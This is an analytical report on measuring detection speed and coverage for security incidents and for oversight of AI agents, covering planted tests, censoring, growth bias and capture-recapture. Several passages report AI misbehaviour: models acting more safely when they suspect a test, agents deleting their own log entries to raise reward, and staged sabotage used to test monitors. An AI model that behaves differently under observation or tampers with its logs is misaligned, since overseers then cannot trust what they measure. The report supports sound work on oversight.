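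One likely reason is, again, that alerts vary in difficulty. Gwavava and Morin note that an experienced analyst may choose the most complex alerts and so close few tickets, while a poor analyst can score well by hurrying through easy ones. Analysts in this centre also seemed to have an incentive to chase their scores at the expense of the centre's goals. The study covers only one centre, and its benchmark is a subjective rating, which could also be wrong. But it is better evidence than a general complaint, because it shows that the metrics and the ratings differed for the same analysts.

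More recent work hasn't settled how well speed figures measure capability. Vahteri's (2025) master's thesis, *Framework for SOC performance metrics and enhancement*, starts from the view that existing ways of measuring security operations centres are inadequate, but bases this on practical experience rather than a test.

### Medians, percentiles, pooling and grouping

Nash would rather drop the averages and investigate incidents individually. For managers who insist on numbers, she suggests counting how many people and teams each incident involved, how many people read the write-up, and how many near misses the company had. Some of these counts have the same weakness as incident times. An incident may involve six teams because it was hard or because the company was badly organised. Nash concedes that deciding what counts as a near miss may be as hard as defining MTTR.

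Most organisations will probably keep using time-based metrics. In *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, De Vesine and Luck share the sceptics' view of MTTR but say that engineers can't tell a business to stop measuring it without offering an alternative. Several fixes for time-based metrics are already in use.

Rootly's *Incident response metrics*, a vendor's guide, recommends publishing the median and the 90th percentile alongside the mean, because a single long outage can double the mean. The median avoids that problem, and it also shows improvement with fewer incidents. In the lognormal example, the median would show a halving with about 60 incidents a year as clearly as the mean would with 170. With only 12 incidents, the gain is slight. After a true halving, the median would still rise about one time in six, compared with one in five for the mean.

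The median also doesn't account for how difficult incidents are, and it can be more misleading than the mean. When the freight company prevented six easy incidents, its mean rose from 11.3 days to 20.7, while its median rose from 2 days to 30.

The 90th percentile detection time is the time within which an organisation detects 90% of the incidents it finds. Unlike the median, it reflects the slow incidents, which are often the ones a manager should worry about. But in a year with 12 incidents it is roughly the second-longest time, so it depends almost entirely on one or two cases.

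A company can instead report how often it meets a time limit. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* sets a target of mitigating more than 80% of its severe incidents within 30 minutes and detecting more than 80% of them internally. One very long incident can't distort this kind of share, but an incident that misses the limit by a minute counts the same as one that misses it by a month. With 12 incidents, each one changes the share by about 8 percentage points.

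Pooling incidents from many organisations gives far more data. In its *Industry benchmark report*, the software company incident.io sorts its customers into three groups by number of employees and reports medians for each. Such a benchmark can be quite stable if it covers enough customers. But it describes a typical company of a given size, and the freight company would still be comparing it with its own unreliable average of a dozen incidents. It also wouldn't know whether the other companies had faced easier incidents.

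Reporting severe incidents separately stops a slow but harmless log update from outweighing a disaster. But if duration and severity are as unrelated as the VOID researchers found, the times within each group will probably vary about as widely as before, and each group will contain fewer incidents.

In security, grouping by severity has the same weakness as grouping by detection source. An intrusion that a team stops on the first day may never become severe, so a team that gets faster can report a slower average for its severe incidents. Grouping incidents by how hard they were to notice would avoid this, but after a real incident the main evidence of that difficulty is usually how long the team took to notice it.

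## The view that speed is informative when the start of the event is known

A company that stages a harmless incident knows to the second when it started, and can tell if nobody notices it. It can stage the same incident again the next year to see whether its staff have become quicker. People who hold the third view therefore still use speed to measure oversight, but only for events with a recorded start.

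### Two metrics from AI research

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for companies that let AI systems do part of their AI research. By their definition, a company oversees this work to the extent that it understands the work and uses that understanding to control it, for instance by checking AI-written code for errors. They distinguish three quantities:

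- Oversight capacity is the ability to oversee, which depends on expertise, staff time and monitoring tools.
- Oversight achieved is how much overseeing actually happens.
- Oversight demand is how much overseeing the work needs.

A company can have plenty of capacity and still achieve little, because oversight costs money or because people neglect it. The freight company's monitor was part of its capacity, but the company achieved nothing with it during the five days the alert went unread. Demand can also change while capacity stays the same. If the company ran ten times as many agents with the same monitor and the same analyst, its detection times would probably get longer.

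Two of the 14 metrics directly concern speed and detection. For the first, a company randomly samples its AI systems' outputs, such as code changes or analyses of experiments. It records whether a person reviewed each output, what defects it had, how severe they were and when someone discovered them. It reports the share of outputs with defects and the time to discovery for each level of severity.

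These defects are real, but they are much easier to date than intrusions because software teams usually keep a dated record of every change. As with intrusions, catching a defect early may stop it from becoming severe. In a different metric, for sabotage attempts, Chan and colleagues count the damage an attempt could have done had it succeeded, and the same rule would work for defects. A harder problem is that undiscovered defects have no discovery time. Existing checks may also be better at catching human errors than AI errors.

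For the second metric, the company instructs an AI system to subvert its research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, and measures the percentage of attempts that its normal oversight systems catch. This doesn't depend on anyone finding a real failure. Chan and colleagues treat the result as a measure of oversight capacity rather than of oversight achieved, because it comes from a controlled experiment. It doesn't show how often AI systems would attempt sabotage unprompted. The test also has to run in an isolated copy of the company's systems to prevent real harm, which makes it less realistic.

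They ask only for the percentage of attempts caught, but timing the catches would be a small addition, since the experimenters know when each attempt began. The resulting detection time would take account of the failures nobody noticed.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics lag behind events, so there may be little time left to act once a figure looks worrying. Companies may also define the categories differently, and outsiders may struggle to verify figures companies collect about themselves.

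Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, emphasise the point about lag and add that the metrics come with no threshold for action, asking "what value of metrics indicates excessive risk?" They also object that the sabotage experiments mainly test automated systems, not whether the people in charge understand the work. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If those people can't, they would have to pause work on it, and on any release that depends on it, until they have fixed the problem.

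The complaint about lag is fair for the discovery times of real defects, but much weaker for staged failures, which a company can run before anything has gone wrong. The missing threshold is a real gap, but a company could fill it by deciding in advance, say, to restrict its agents if its staff miss more than a tenth of the staged failures. The exact number would be somewhat arbitrary, but so is the pass mark in an oral exam. Comprehension audits also don't test whether staff notice failures. An engineer may be able to explain every part of an agent's work and still not notice when the agent opens the wrong database.

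### How a planted test works

A planted test is a harmless staged incident with a known start time. Suppose the freight company wants to know how soon it would notice an agent opening salary records without permission. It could proceed as follows:

1. Someone outside the security team writes down what will happen, what will count as detection and how long the test will run, say 30 days.
2. The tester builds a decoy payroll database full of invented salaries and denies the company's agents permission to open it.
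3. The tester picks a start time at random, nights and weekends included, and tells only the one or two people who could call the test off in an emergency.
4. At that time a test agent opens the decoy, and the tester records the moment.
5. Everyone else works as usual. The tester notes when a monitor raises an alert, when an analyst recognises the incident and when the agent can no longer continue.
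6. After 30 days the tester removes the decoy, tells the team what happened and, if nobody noticed, records a miss.

The tester chose the start, so nobody can later dispute whether the incident began on 2, 4 or 9 March. The separate times in the fifth step also show where any delay came from.

The tester could instead insert a recording of an earlier agent's misbehaviour into the logs. This is cheaper and safer than using a live agent, and exactly repeatable, but it can test only detection, not containment, because there is nothing to shut down.

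A security team that chooses its own tests will be tempted to choose easy ones, so it matters who runs them. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that AI developers let independent evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether monitors flag harmful behaviour by the company's own agents and whether anyone reviews the flags. Unannounced assessments are one option in the paper. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's agent monitoring in this way and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about.

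### Planted attacks in a security operations centre

In *SAIBERSOC*, Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) tested whether planted attacks could reveal a small change in how a security operations centre was set up. They took the principle from LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory whose staff must also check that their detectors work without an independent list of the real events.

The researchers used a real centre at a university, with 124 students in 63 groups as its analysts. They left the detection software on its default settings for 32 groups. For the other 31, they switched off 2,753 rules (14% of those active) that raised alerts about things that didn't concern the university, such as the use of chat programs. Then they inserted two attacks into recorded network traffic and gave the groups 50 minutes. One attack imitated Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, and set off several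 high-priority alerts. The other exploited a flaw in a mail program called Exim and set off only one. Switching off the rules didn't affect any of these alerts.

| Planted attack | Found with default settings | Found with fewer irrelevant alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai | 10 of 32 groups | 12 of 31 groups |
| Exim | 9 of 32 groups | 17 of 31 groups |

The share of groups that found the Exim attack rose from 28% to 55% when there were fewer distractions. Rosso and colleagues describe this as about three times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of groups nearly doubled. There was no noticeable difference for Mirai.

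This result is encouraging for planted tests. Every group faced the same two attacks. Real incidents differ in difficulty, so an average over them would have been unlikely to reveal such a change.

The results also show that testers can easily misjudge difficulty. Rosso and colleagues considered Exim the harder attack because it set off fewer alerts, but among the groups with fewer distractions, more found Exim than Mirai. A company should probably judge how hard its tests are by how often people pass them.

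There are several reasons for caution. The analysts were students, they knew that at least one attack was coming, and they earned extra credit for identifying an attacker. Only 48 of their 162 reports concerned the planted attacks. A team that reports everything suspicious will find every planted test, so a detection rate means little without the number of false alarms. The experiment measured whether the groups found the attacks, not how quickly, although the same method could also measure speed.

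### False weapons in airport baggage

Airports have run planted tests on a far larger scale. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, the machine immediately shows whether the image was a test. Screeners are scored on the share of projected threats they catch. Under European Union rules, those who score below a minimum need extra training, which is the kind of threshold that Bodkin and colleagues want.

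Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests that 728 screeners at a European airport took over four years. They wanted to know how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones, and whether the scores reflect an ability to find real weapons.

Comparing individuals reliably takes many tests. In the first half-year, each screener needed 93 tests before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than chance. By the last half-year, the number had doubled to 189. The average score had risen by then, so the screeners differed less and were harder to tell apart. A company that wants to rank its analysts would face the same problem, and few companies could plant a hundred tests for each analyst. Measuring a whole team is easier because all the team's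 tests can count towards one figure.

Buser and colleagues compared the projection scores with the results of nearly 1,200 more realistic covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of the items. A projection score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% better odds of catching the item. But the average projection score was higher than the covert result, so a screener who catches 90% of projected weapons will probably catch fewer than 90% of real ones.

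This suggests that planted tests are better for comparisons than for absolute claims. If the freight company's staff found 60% of planted tests last year and 80% this year, they have probably improved. The result doesn't show that they find 80% of real incidents.

The airport evidence is more informative about coverage than about speed. CASRA (2024), a research centre for aviation security, measured both in a field study of 669,168 decisions by 1,706 screeners, recording how often they caught the projected threat and how long they spent on each image. But screeners have only seconds to decide and can't recheck a bag once it has gone through, whereas an analyst who overlooks an agent's action may still find it in the logs days later.

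Frequent tests can also make people better at detecting threats. People are more likely to miss things that they rarely see, and airports project images of threats onto bag scans partly to make threats less rare. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, 2.9% of bags contained a projected image. Screeners there may be better at finding real weapons than they would be without the tests. That is a good reason to run tests, but it makes the scores a poor guide to how well people detect threats in places that don't run them. A company that plants four tests a year would probably get little of this benefit.

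### How to count the tests that nobody noticed

Suppose the freight company plants 20 tests and gives each one 30 days. Its staff find 12 within an hour, another four within a day, and the last four never. If the first 12 took half an hour each on average and the next four took 12 hours each, the mean time to detect over the tests they found is:

(12 × 0.5 + 4 × 12) ÷ 16 ≈ 3.4 hours

That sounds excellent, but the mean leaves out the fifth of the tests that the company missed.

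A better summary is the share of all tests that staff have detected by time t:

F(t) = (number of tests detected by time t) ÷ (number of tests planted)

For the freight company, F is 60% at one hour and 80% at one day, and it stays at 80% until day 30. When F is plotted against time, the curve's early height shows how quickly the staff find things (speed), and the level where it flattens shows how much they find at all (coverage).

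Statisticians call the four missed tests censored, because the company knows only that finding them would have taken more than 30 days. Counting each as 30 days gives a minimum mean of about 147 hours, or six days. With a 90-day window and the same four misses, the minimum would be 18 days. The mean over all the tests therefore depends heavily on when the company stopped waiting, while the curve up to day 30 would be the same in both cases.

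The mean detection time over found tests can move in the wrong direction. It falls if the company switches off the monitor that caught the four slower cases, and it rises if the company starts reviewing its logs more thoroughly and finds two of the four missed tests after ten days.

| | Found within an hour | Found within a day | Found within 30 days | Mean over found tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
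| Original result | 60% | 80% | 80% | 3.4 hours |
| Monitor switched off | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.5 hours |
| Better log reviews | 60% | 80% | 90% | 29.7 hours |

Going by the mean alone, a manager would praise the team for switching off the monitor and blame it for reviewing the logs.

Sometimes a company has to end a test early, perhaps because it is replacing the server that holds the decoy. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a trial, handles such cases. Each time someone detects a test, the method multiplies the share still undetected by 1 − d/n, where d is the number of tests detected at that moment and n is the number still running undetected just before. Suppose four tests, 20% of the total, remain undetected. The company ends one of them on day 10, and an analyst finds one of the other three on day 20. The undetected share falls to 20% × (1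 − 1/3), or about 13%, which gives a detected share of about 87%. Treating the cancelled test as a miss would give 85%, and leaving it out would give 89%. The method assumes that the cancelled test was no easier or harder to find than the others.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If the true chance of missing a test is p, the chance of finding all n tests is (1 − p)^n. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is usually taken to be the one at which that chance is 5%:

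(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a company that finds all of 60 planted tests can be fairly confident that it would miss no more than about 5% of similar tests. After 12 tests without a miss, the limit is about 22%, and lowering it to 1% would take 300 such tests. The rule assumes that the tests are independent, so 60 copies of the same decoy would mostly show that the company can find that decoy.

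With four misses in 20, the freight company's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. Even a drop to one miss in 20 the next year might be due to chance. If the five misses were spread at random over the two years' tests, the second year would have one or none about one time in six. Planted tests still leave the problem of small numbers, but a company can solve it by planting more, whereas it would have to suffer more real incidents to get a better average from those.

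### Failures that nobody imagined

Testers can only plant failures they have thought of. The freight company might find every decoy database and still overlook an agent that pays the wrong suppliers. A high detection rate therefore applies only to the kinds of failure in the tests, and calling it "coverage" without saying so would be misleading.

A miss is more informative than a success in this respect. If an agent opens a decoy payroll database and nobody notices for 30 days, the company learns that it has a serious gap, whatever else agents might do. Noticing within the hour shows only that this particular gap is closed.

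Testers can cover more kinds of failure by copying real incidents and near misses, including those at other companies, and by asking outsiders to design some of the tests. Random checks of real work, as in Chan and colleagues' defect metric, can find kinds of failure that nobody would have thought to plant. EleutherAI, a research group, suggests re-examining older models with newer audits to estimate how much misbehaviour the original audits caught. None of these methods guarantees a complete list, but testers can add kinds of failure discovered by chance to later tests.

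Planted tests also can't show how common each failure is. A company that catches 95% of staged data leaks and 50% of staged payment errors may have good or poor oversight, depending on which failure its agents cause more often. It needs records of real incidents to find out.

### Tests that staff recognise

Another objection is that staff learn what the tests look like. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from the screeners' own airport. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. In some, a weapon seemed to pass through another object, and in others it was somewhere no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the scores probably overestimate how well screeners find real threats.

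The screeners judged only 8% of the images unrealistic when the machine put the weapon in a bag or suitcase, but 65% when it put the weapon among loose items in a tray. Better placement could therefore fix much of the problem. For the same reason, the freight company should put its decoy where a real payroll database would be, with a believable name and recent records.

Familiarity with the tests is harder to fix. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners' scores rose over the four years because the screeners got better at finding weapons or because they had seen the same images so often, even though the airport replaced at least a tenth of its images every year. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. But new tests may be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes it difficult to compare years. A sensible compromise would be to keep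 a few tests secret and reuse them sparingly, while changing the rest.

Staff who recognise tests may also become careless about everything else. Screeners who only see projected threats may assume that a bag is safe once the machine shows that it contains no test. An analyst who has seen ten decoys might dismiss a real alert as another decoy. A company should therefore have its staff treat every alert as real until the tester says otherwise.

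### Tests that AI models recognise

Recent AI models sometimes suspect that they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. *SayDo* (2026) examined how safely models act when they control robots. In hazardous tasks where the model's reasoning was visible, it suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of cases where the model gave a single answer and 6% of cases where it kept controlling the robot. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others.

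Suspicion may not explain the whole gap, since the episodes that looked most like tests may also have had the most obvious hazards. Suspicion also didn't always make the model careful. In one episode, it reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation where the correct answer might be to refuse, and then did what the operator had told it to do.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites further evidence. In one of Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.7, the model mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, found that training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

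These findings are most damaging to tests of whether a model would misbehave. A planted test measures whether the company would notice misbehaviour. The tester doesn't need to fool the test agent, which either opens the decoy on the tester's instructions or is replaced by a recording. But an agent told to misbehave may do so more clumsily than one that is really trying to avoid attention, which would make the company's detection times look too good. Many monitors are also AI models, and they might treat a log differently if it looks staged. The results from *SayDo* don't show how often that happens, because the models studied were carrying out tasks rather than monitoring other models.

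More realistic tests should help with both problems. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes several ways to build them from real use. One replays a real agent's session and adds the test at the end. Another has the model continue the beginnings of real, anonymised conversations. With this second method, models suspect a test about as often as they do in ordinary use.

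Realistic surroundings won't help if the task itself reveals that it is a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that this may be unavoidable for some of the most serious risks, because models probably aren't yet doing the high-stakes work in which those risks would arise. A model that suddenly gets the chance to sabotage a major research project has good reason to suspect a test. AI developers, who most need to test for such failures, may therefore find it hardest to make their tests convincing. The freight company can do this more easily, because it is ordinary for an invoice agent to come across a payroll database.

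## How undetected incidents distort detection times

A company that plants 20 tests and finds 16 knows that it missed four. It has no such list of its real incidents, so its average detection time covers only the ones somebody found. Those probably aren't typical, because incidents that are hard to notice tend to take longer to find and are also more likely to be missed altogether. This survivorship bias usually makes an organisation look faster than it is, and it can also make the better of two organisations look worse.

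### How finding more incidents lengthens the average

Suppose two organisations each suffer 100 intrusions in a year. Both find the same 60 easy ones, after 10 days each. The second also finds 30 hard ones, after 100 days each. Its mean detection time is:

(60 × 10 + 30 × 100) ÷ 90 = 40 days

The second organisation did everything the first did and caught 30 more intruders, but the first looks four times as fast because its mean detection time is 10 days and the second's is 40.

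A fair comparison would have to include the intrusions that nobody found. The last row of this table uses an assumed duration of one year for each.

| | First organisation | Second organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions found | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Mean over those found | 10 days | 40 days |
| Median over those found | 10 days | 10 days |
| Mean over all 100 | 152 days | 73 days |

A year is an arbitrary choice, but the second organisation does better as long as the missed intrusions last more than 100 days on average. Its extra work doesn't change the median.

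In practice, neither organisation can fill in the last row, because neither knows that there were 100 intrusions. Publishing both the mean detection time and the number of intrusions found would help a little, but the second organisation could also have found 90 rather than 60 because it had more intruders.

A late discovery, such as Anthropic's of an agent incident in January, lengthens the average in the same way.

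### Incidents that come to light after the count

Some of the missing incidents will be found later. If the freight company draws up its annual record on 31 December, an incident that began on 1 December can appear only if somebody found it within 30 days. Every detection time recorded for December's incidents will therefore be 30 days or less, however slow the company is at finding them.

Incidents that nobody has detected yet are missing from the data on detection times, a problem statisticians call right truncation. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) explains it for incubation periods, the time between infection and the first symptoms. Doctors rarely learn of an infection until the patient has symptoms, so early in an outbreak the patients with long incubation periods are missing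 from the data and the average comes out too short.

Right truncation, which leaves cases out of the record, is easy to confuse with censoring. The planted tests that nobody noticed were censored, but they were still in the record.

The Kaplan–Meier method can help with planted tests but not with real incidents, because it requires the number of incidents still running undetected at each step, and nobody has that number for real incidents. Suppose 20 real incidents turn out just as the 20 planted tests did, with 16 found within a day and four never found. For the planted tests, the method starts with all 20 cases and correctly estimates the detected share at 80%. For the real incidents, it starts with only the 16 on record, all found within a day, so it estimates the detected share at 100%.

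Other methods do deal with truncated data, by using old incidents to estimate how many recent ones are still to come. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, did this for a large collection of incidents at US companies. They first estimated F(a), the share of incidents that become known within a months of happening, and then corrected the count for each month:

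corrected count = reported count ÷ F(a)

If 30 incidents from June are in the database by December, and experience suggests that 30% of incidents become known within six months, the corrected count for June is 100. The number of incidents in the most recent months fell in the raw data but rose after the correction.

The paper measures delays from the incident to its appearance in public records, so they include the time a company took to admit what it had found. It estimates that organisations discovered only 8% to 18% of incidents almost immediately, based on a curve fitted to the delays rather than a direct count.

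The correction has serious weaknesses. It has no direct evidence about delays longer than the longest one observed so far. Sangari and Dallal extend their curve beyond that point, but they note that many curves fit the observed delays about equally well and give very different numbers of incidents with longer delays. When they checked their corrections against reports that arrived over the following year, those made with data to 2017 were too low for recent months, and most of those made with data to 2018 were too high.

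The delays also change over time. The average of the shorter delays rose from under 60 days before early 2016 to about 140 days in early 2018. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) likewise found that delays may not be constant, and that ignoring this can lead to underestimating the number of breaches still to be reported.

The correction's main limitation is that it adds only incidents that will eventually be detected. If an intruder leaves after a year and is never detected, the incident won't appear in any later edition of the database, and so won't affect F(a).

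### What growth does to the average

Annual breach reports usually group breaches by when they were found or investigated. An intrusion that began in 2023 and was discovered in 2025 counts towards 2025, so the reports do include long detection delays. But they include too few if the number of incidents is growing.

Suppose a company has 100 incidents one year and 200 the next, and it detects half of each year's incidents immediately and the other half exactly a year later. In the second year, it detects 100 of that year's incidents immediately, along with 50 left over from the first year. The true mean detection time is six months, but the mean for incidents detected in the second year is only four months, because the slow detections come from the first year, when there were fewer incidents.

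The general formula follows from the same reasoning. Let f(t) be the true distribution of detection times, and let the number of new incidents grow at a steady rate g. An incident that somebody detects today after t days began t days ago, when new incidents were fewer by a factor of e^(−gt). Among today's detections, the distribution of detection times is therefore:

b(t) = e^(−gt) f(t) ÷ ∫ e^(−gx) f(x) dx

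The integral makes the shares add up to one. Epidemiologists use this formula for incubation periods in a growing epidemic, for example in *Detecting changes in generation and serial intervals under varying pathogen biology*.

The simplest case is one in which an undetected incident has the same chance of detection every day. Detection times then follow an exponential distribution, f(t) = λe^(−λt), with a mean of 1/λ. Multiplying by e^(−gt) gives another exponential distribution with λ + g in place of λ, so the mean of current detections is:

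1 ÷ (λ + g)

Take a true mean of 183 days, which is the figure IBM gave for identifying a breach in 2026, and suppose that incidents double every year. Then λ is 1/183, or about 0.00546 per day, and g is ln 2 ÷ 365, or about 0.00190 per day. The mean of current detections is:

1 ÷ (0.00546 + 0.00190) ≈ 136 days

The company would report a detection time 47 days shorter than the true one, even if it eventually found every incident and dated it exactly.

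IBM's mean of 183 days includes only breaches that somebody found. If breaches had been doubling every year, a reported mean of 183 days would imply a true mean of about 280. There is no particular reason to think they have been, so this only indicates how large the error could get.

Real detection times have a longer tail than the exponential distribution, which increases the distortion. With a lognormal distribution that has the same true mean of 183 days and a sigma of 1.5, as in the earlier example, yearly doubling would lower the reported mean to about 88 days.

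Growth in agent use barely changes the measured mean when detection is fast. A true mean of 14 days is measured as 13.6, and the effect is negligible for an automated monitor that catches an agent within seconds. The distortion is large when detection is slow and a company's use of agents is growing quickly. If a company's agents and their incidents doubled every three months, a true mean of 183 days would be measured as about 77. Once the company stopped adding agents, the figure would gradually rise back to 183 days, and a manager might well blame the security team for the increase.

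### Lost start dates

Investigators often can't find when an incident started, because the logs from that time are gone. They then have to date it from the earliest surviving trace, which makes the incident look shorter than it was.

Suppose three intruders spend 50, 200 and 400 days in the freight company's network before anyone notices. If the company keeps its logs for 90 days and has no other evidence, it will record 50, 90 and 90 days, for a mean of 77 days, when the true mean is 217. If it had kept its logs for a year, it would have recorded 50, 200 and 365 days, so better record-keeping would have raised its reported mean from 77 to 205 days.

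The intrusions using the BRICKSTORM program are a real case of this. They lasted 393 days on average, often longer than the victims kept their logs. The attackers mostly chose network appliances that can't run ordinary security software and that security teams often don't monitor, according to *Another BRICKSTORM*, Google's report on the espionage campaign (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025).

The attackers also made the intrusions harder to date. One copy of the program contained a timer that kept it silent until a set date months later, so an investigator who looked only at network traffic would have placed the start of the intrusion much too late. In several cases the attackers had removed the program, and investigators found it only in old backups, without which the victims might never have known about the intrusion.

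The average of 393 days is therefore probably too low. Any intrusion dated from its earliest surviving trace may have begun earlier, and the slowest discoveries had not yet been made. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reported Google's warning that companies may keep uncovering traces of the campaign for at least two more years. The figure is also no guide to intrusions in general, because the cases all come from a single campaign by unusually careful spies.

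Even when the evidence survives, it may be false. In an exercise at a US government agency, testers changed the timestamps on files, and the agency's investigators believed the timestamps and misjudged when the breach had happened. An AI agent might also tamper with evidence. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites a study in which agents deleted entries from their own logs when asked to, and also without being asked when this raised their reward.

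Security software usually can't solve the problem, because it also infers when an incident began from the activity it detected. Metabase, a data-analysis software company, points out that two widely used products date an incident from the earliest activity they detected, and it advises customers to present their time to detect as a lower bound.

Incidents with unknown start dates are easier to handle than missing incidents, because the company at least knows they happened. It can record "at least 90 days" instead of 90. Such a case is censored rather than truncated, so the Kaplan–Meier method can use it. In the example, the company would report one intrusion of 50 days and two of at least 90, instead of a mean of 77 days.

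Kutscher sensibly recommends keeping logs well beyond the usual 90 days, but a company that does so should warn its directors that its dwell times may get longer.

### How much goes unseen

The size of these errors depends on how many incidents organisations miss. Some of the best public evidence on this comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose red teams imitate attackers to test an organisation's defences. These exercises are large-scale planted tests, because the red team knows exactly when it broke in.

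A February 2023 CISA advisory describes a red-team exercise at an organisation with mature security. The red team gained lasting access to the organisation's network and moved between several sites. The defenders noticed nothing throughout the exercise, even when the team tried to provoke a response.

The agency with the false timestamps did no better. Five months after the exercise began, it didn't appear to be investigating, and CISA had to tell the agency's security team about the intrusion. There had been several signs of it. A fault in one of the red team's tools had sent 8 gigabytes of traffic out of the network in an afternoon. The agency's software had blocked several of the tools, but staff didn't always review its alerts. System administrators had spent weeks looking into the odd behaviour without the security team knowing.

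If the agency had dated detection to the day its software blocked the first tool, its time to detect would have looked excellent, even though the red team continued for months afterwards.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes how a CISA team testing the defences of a critical infrastructure organisation got in through a web shell, a small program for controlling a server from outside. Someone had left it there after earlier security testing. The defenders hadn't known about it, and a criminal could have used it first. They detected much of the team's activity on their Linux machines only after CISA had told them how the team got in. They then did quite well and cut the team's access down to four machines.

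In August 2026, CISA described simultaneous tests of two organisations using similar methods. When three employees at a water utility clicked on malicious links, its security staff isolated their computers after about 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The other organisation, which provided government services, never detected the red team. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, reports that its staff looked at alerts from the attack, couldn't work out who owned the system concerned, and marked the alerts as a false alarm. The red team was reading the security staff's email to check whether they had noticed.

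If these had been real attacks, the utility could have reported an average of 11 minutes from start to containment. The government organisation would have had nothing to report, so its average for the year would have been the same as if the attack had never happened. Even the utility's figure needs some care, because CISA resumed the test from a computer inside the utility's network and eventually took full control there too.

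These exercises cover five organisations, and only the utility caught the intruders promptly and without help. This doesn't mean that organisations miss four intrusions in five, because the red teams were skilled professionals and CISA probably publishes the most instructive exercises. But the exercises do show that an organisation with mature security can miss a serious intrusion for months, and its published detection times would not reflect it.

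Research on unreported breaches is less direct evidence, since a company may detect a breach and not report it. This affects average detection times that outsiders calculate from public records, but not the company's own average. Sangari and Dallal cite a major breach at the hotel group Marriott that took place in 2014 and became public in 2018. They add that smaller incidents may never become public, because the law often requires only listed companies and those that hold personal data to report them. Comparisons with insurance claims suggest that public records most often omit incidents at small companies.

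### Estimating the number of missed incidents

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to count animals they can't see. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch some more, and the share of marked fish in the second catch indicates what share of the whole population they marked.

A company can do the same with two ways of finding incidents. Suppose its automated monitor finds 40 incidents in a year, its staff find 30 by reviewing logs, and 12 are on both lists. The staff found 12 of the monitor's 40, or 30%. If they find 30% of all incidents, and they found 30, there must have been about 100:

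40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Between them, the two methods found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, which leaves 42 unseen. Coverage is about 58%.

With so few incidents the estimate is rough. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which compares two sources of data on the disease, uses a version called Chapman's formula that corrects for small numbers:

(41 × 31) ÷ 13 − 1 ≈ 97

The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from about 65 to 129 incidents, so coverage could be anywhere from 45% to 90%. If the method's assumptions hold, the company still knows much more than it did before.

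The most important assumption is that the two ways of finding incidents are independent. If incidents the monitor catches are also more likely to turn up in the log review, the two lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Suppose staff found six of the 12 shared incidents only because the monitor's alerts had led them to the right logs. Without that help they would have found 24 incidents, six of them also on the monitor's list, and the estimate would have been 40 × 24 ÷ 6 = 160 instead of 100.

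Shared blind spots have the same effect. The company might really have had 200 incidents, half of them involving a tool that doesn't write to any log, so that neither the monitor nor the staff could find them. The two lists could still contain 40 and 30 incidents, with 12 on both, and the estimate would still be 100. Capture-recapture can estimate how many incidents both methods happened to miss, but not how many neither could have found.

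The estimate will instead be too high if the company sends its reviewers mainly to systems that the monitor doesn't cover, because the lists will then hardly overlap.

Two lists alone can't show whether they are independent. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, on deaths at work in Norway, quotes earlier researchers as saying that the independence assumption can't be tested directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because checking for dependence between two requires a third. For the freight company, complaints from suppliers and customers would make a good third list, since they don't rely on its logs.

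Theodoro tested the method on AI agents, but to estimate how many actions were missing from their logs, not to count incidents. Each run replayed recorded agent sessions with 316 to 353 actions, and an outage hit two sets of logs at the same time. Estimates from those two sets alone were 54 actions too low on average, and their 95% intervals contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Both sets had lost the same actions, so each looked nearly complete when compared with the other.

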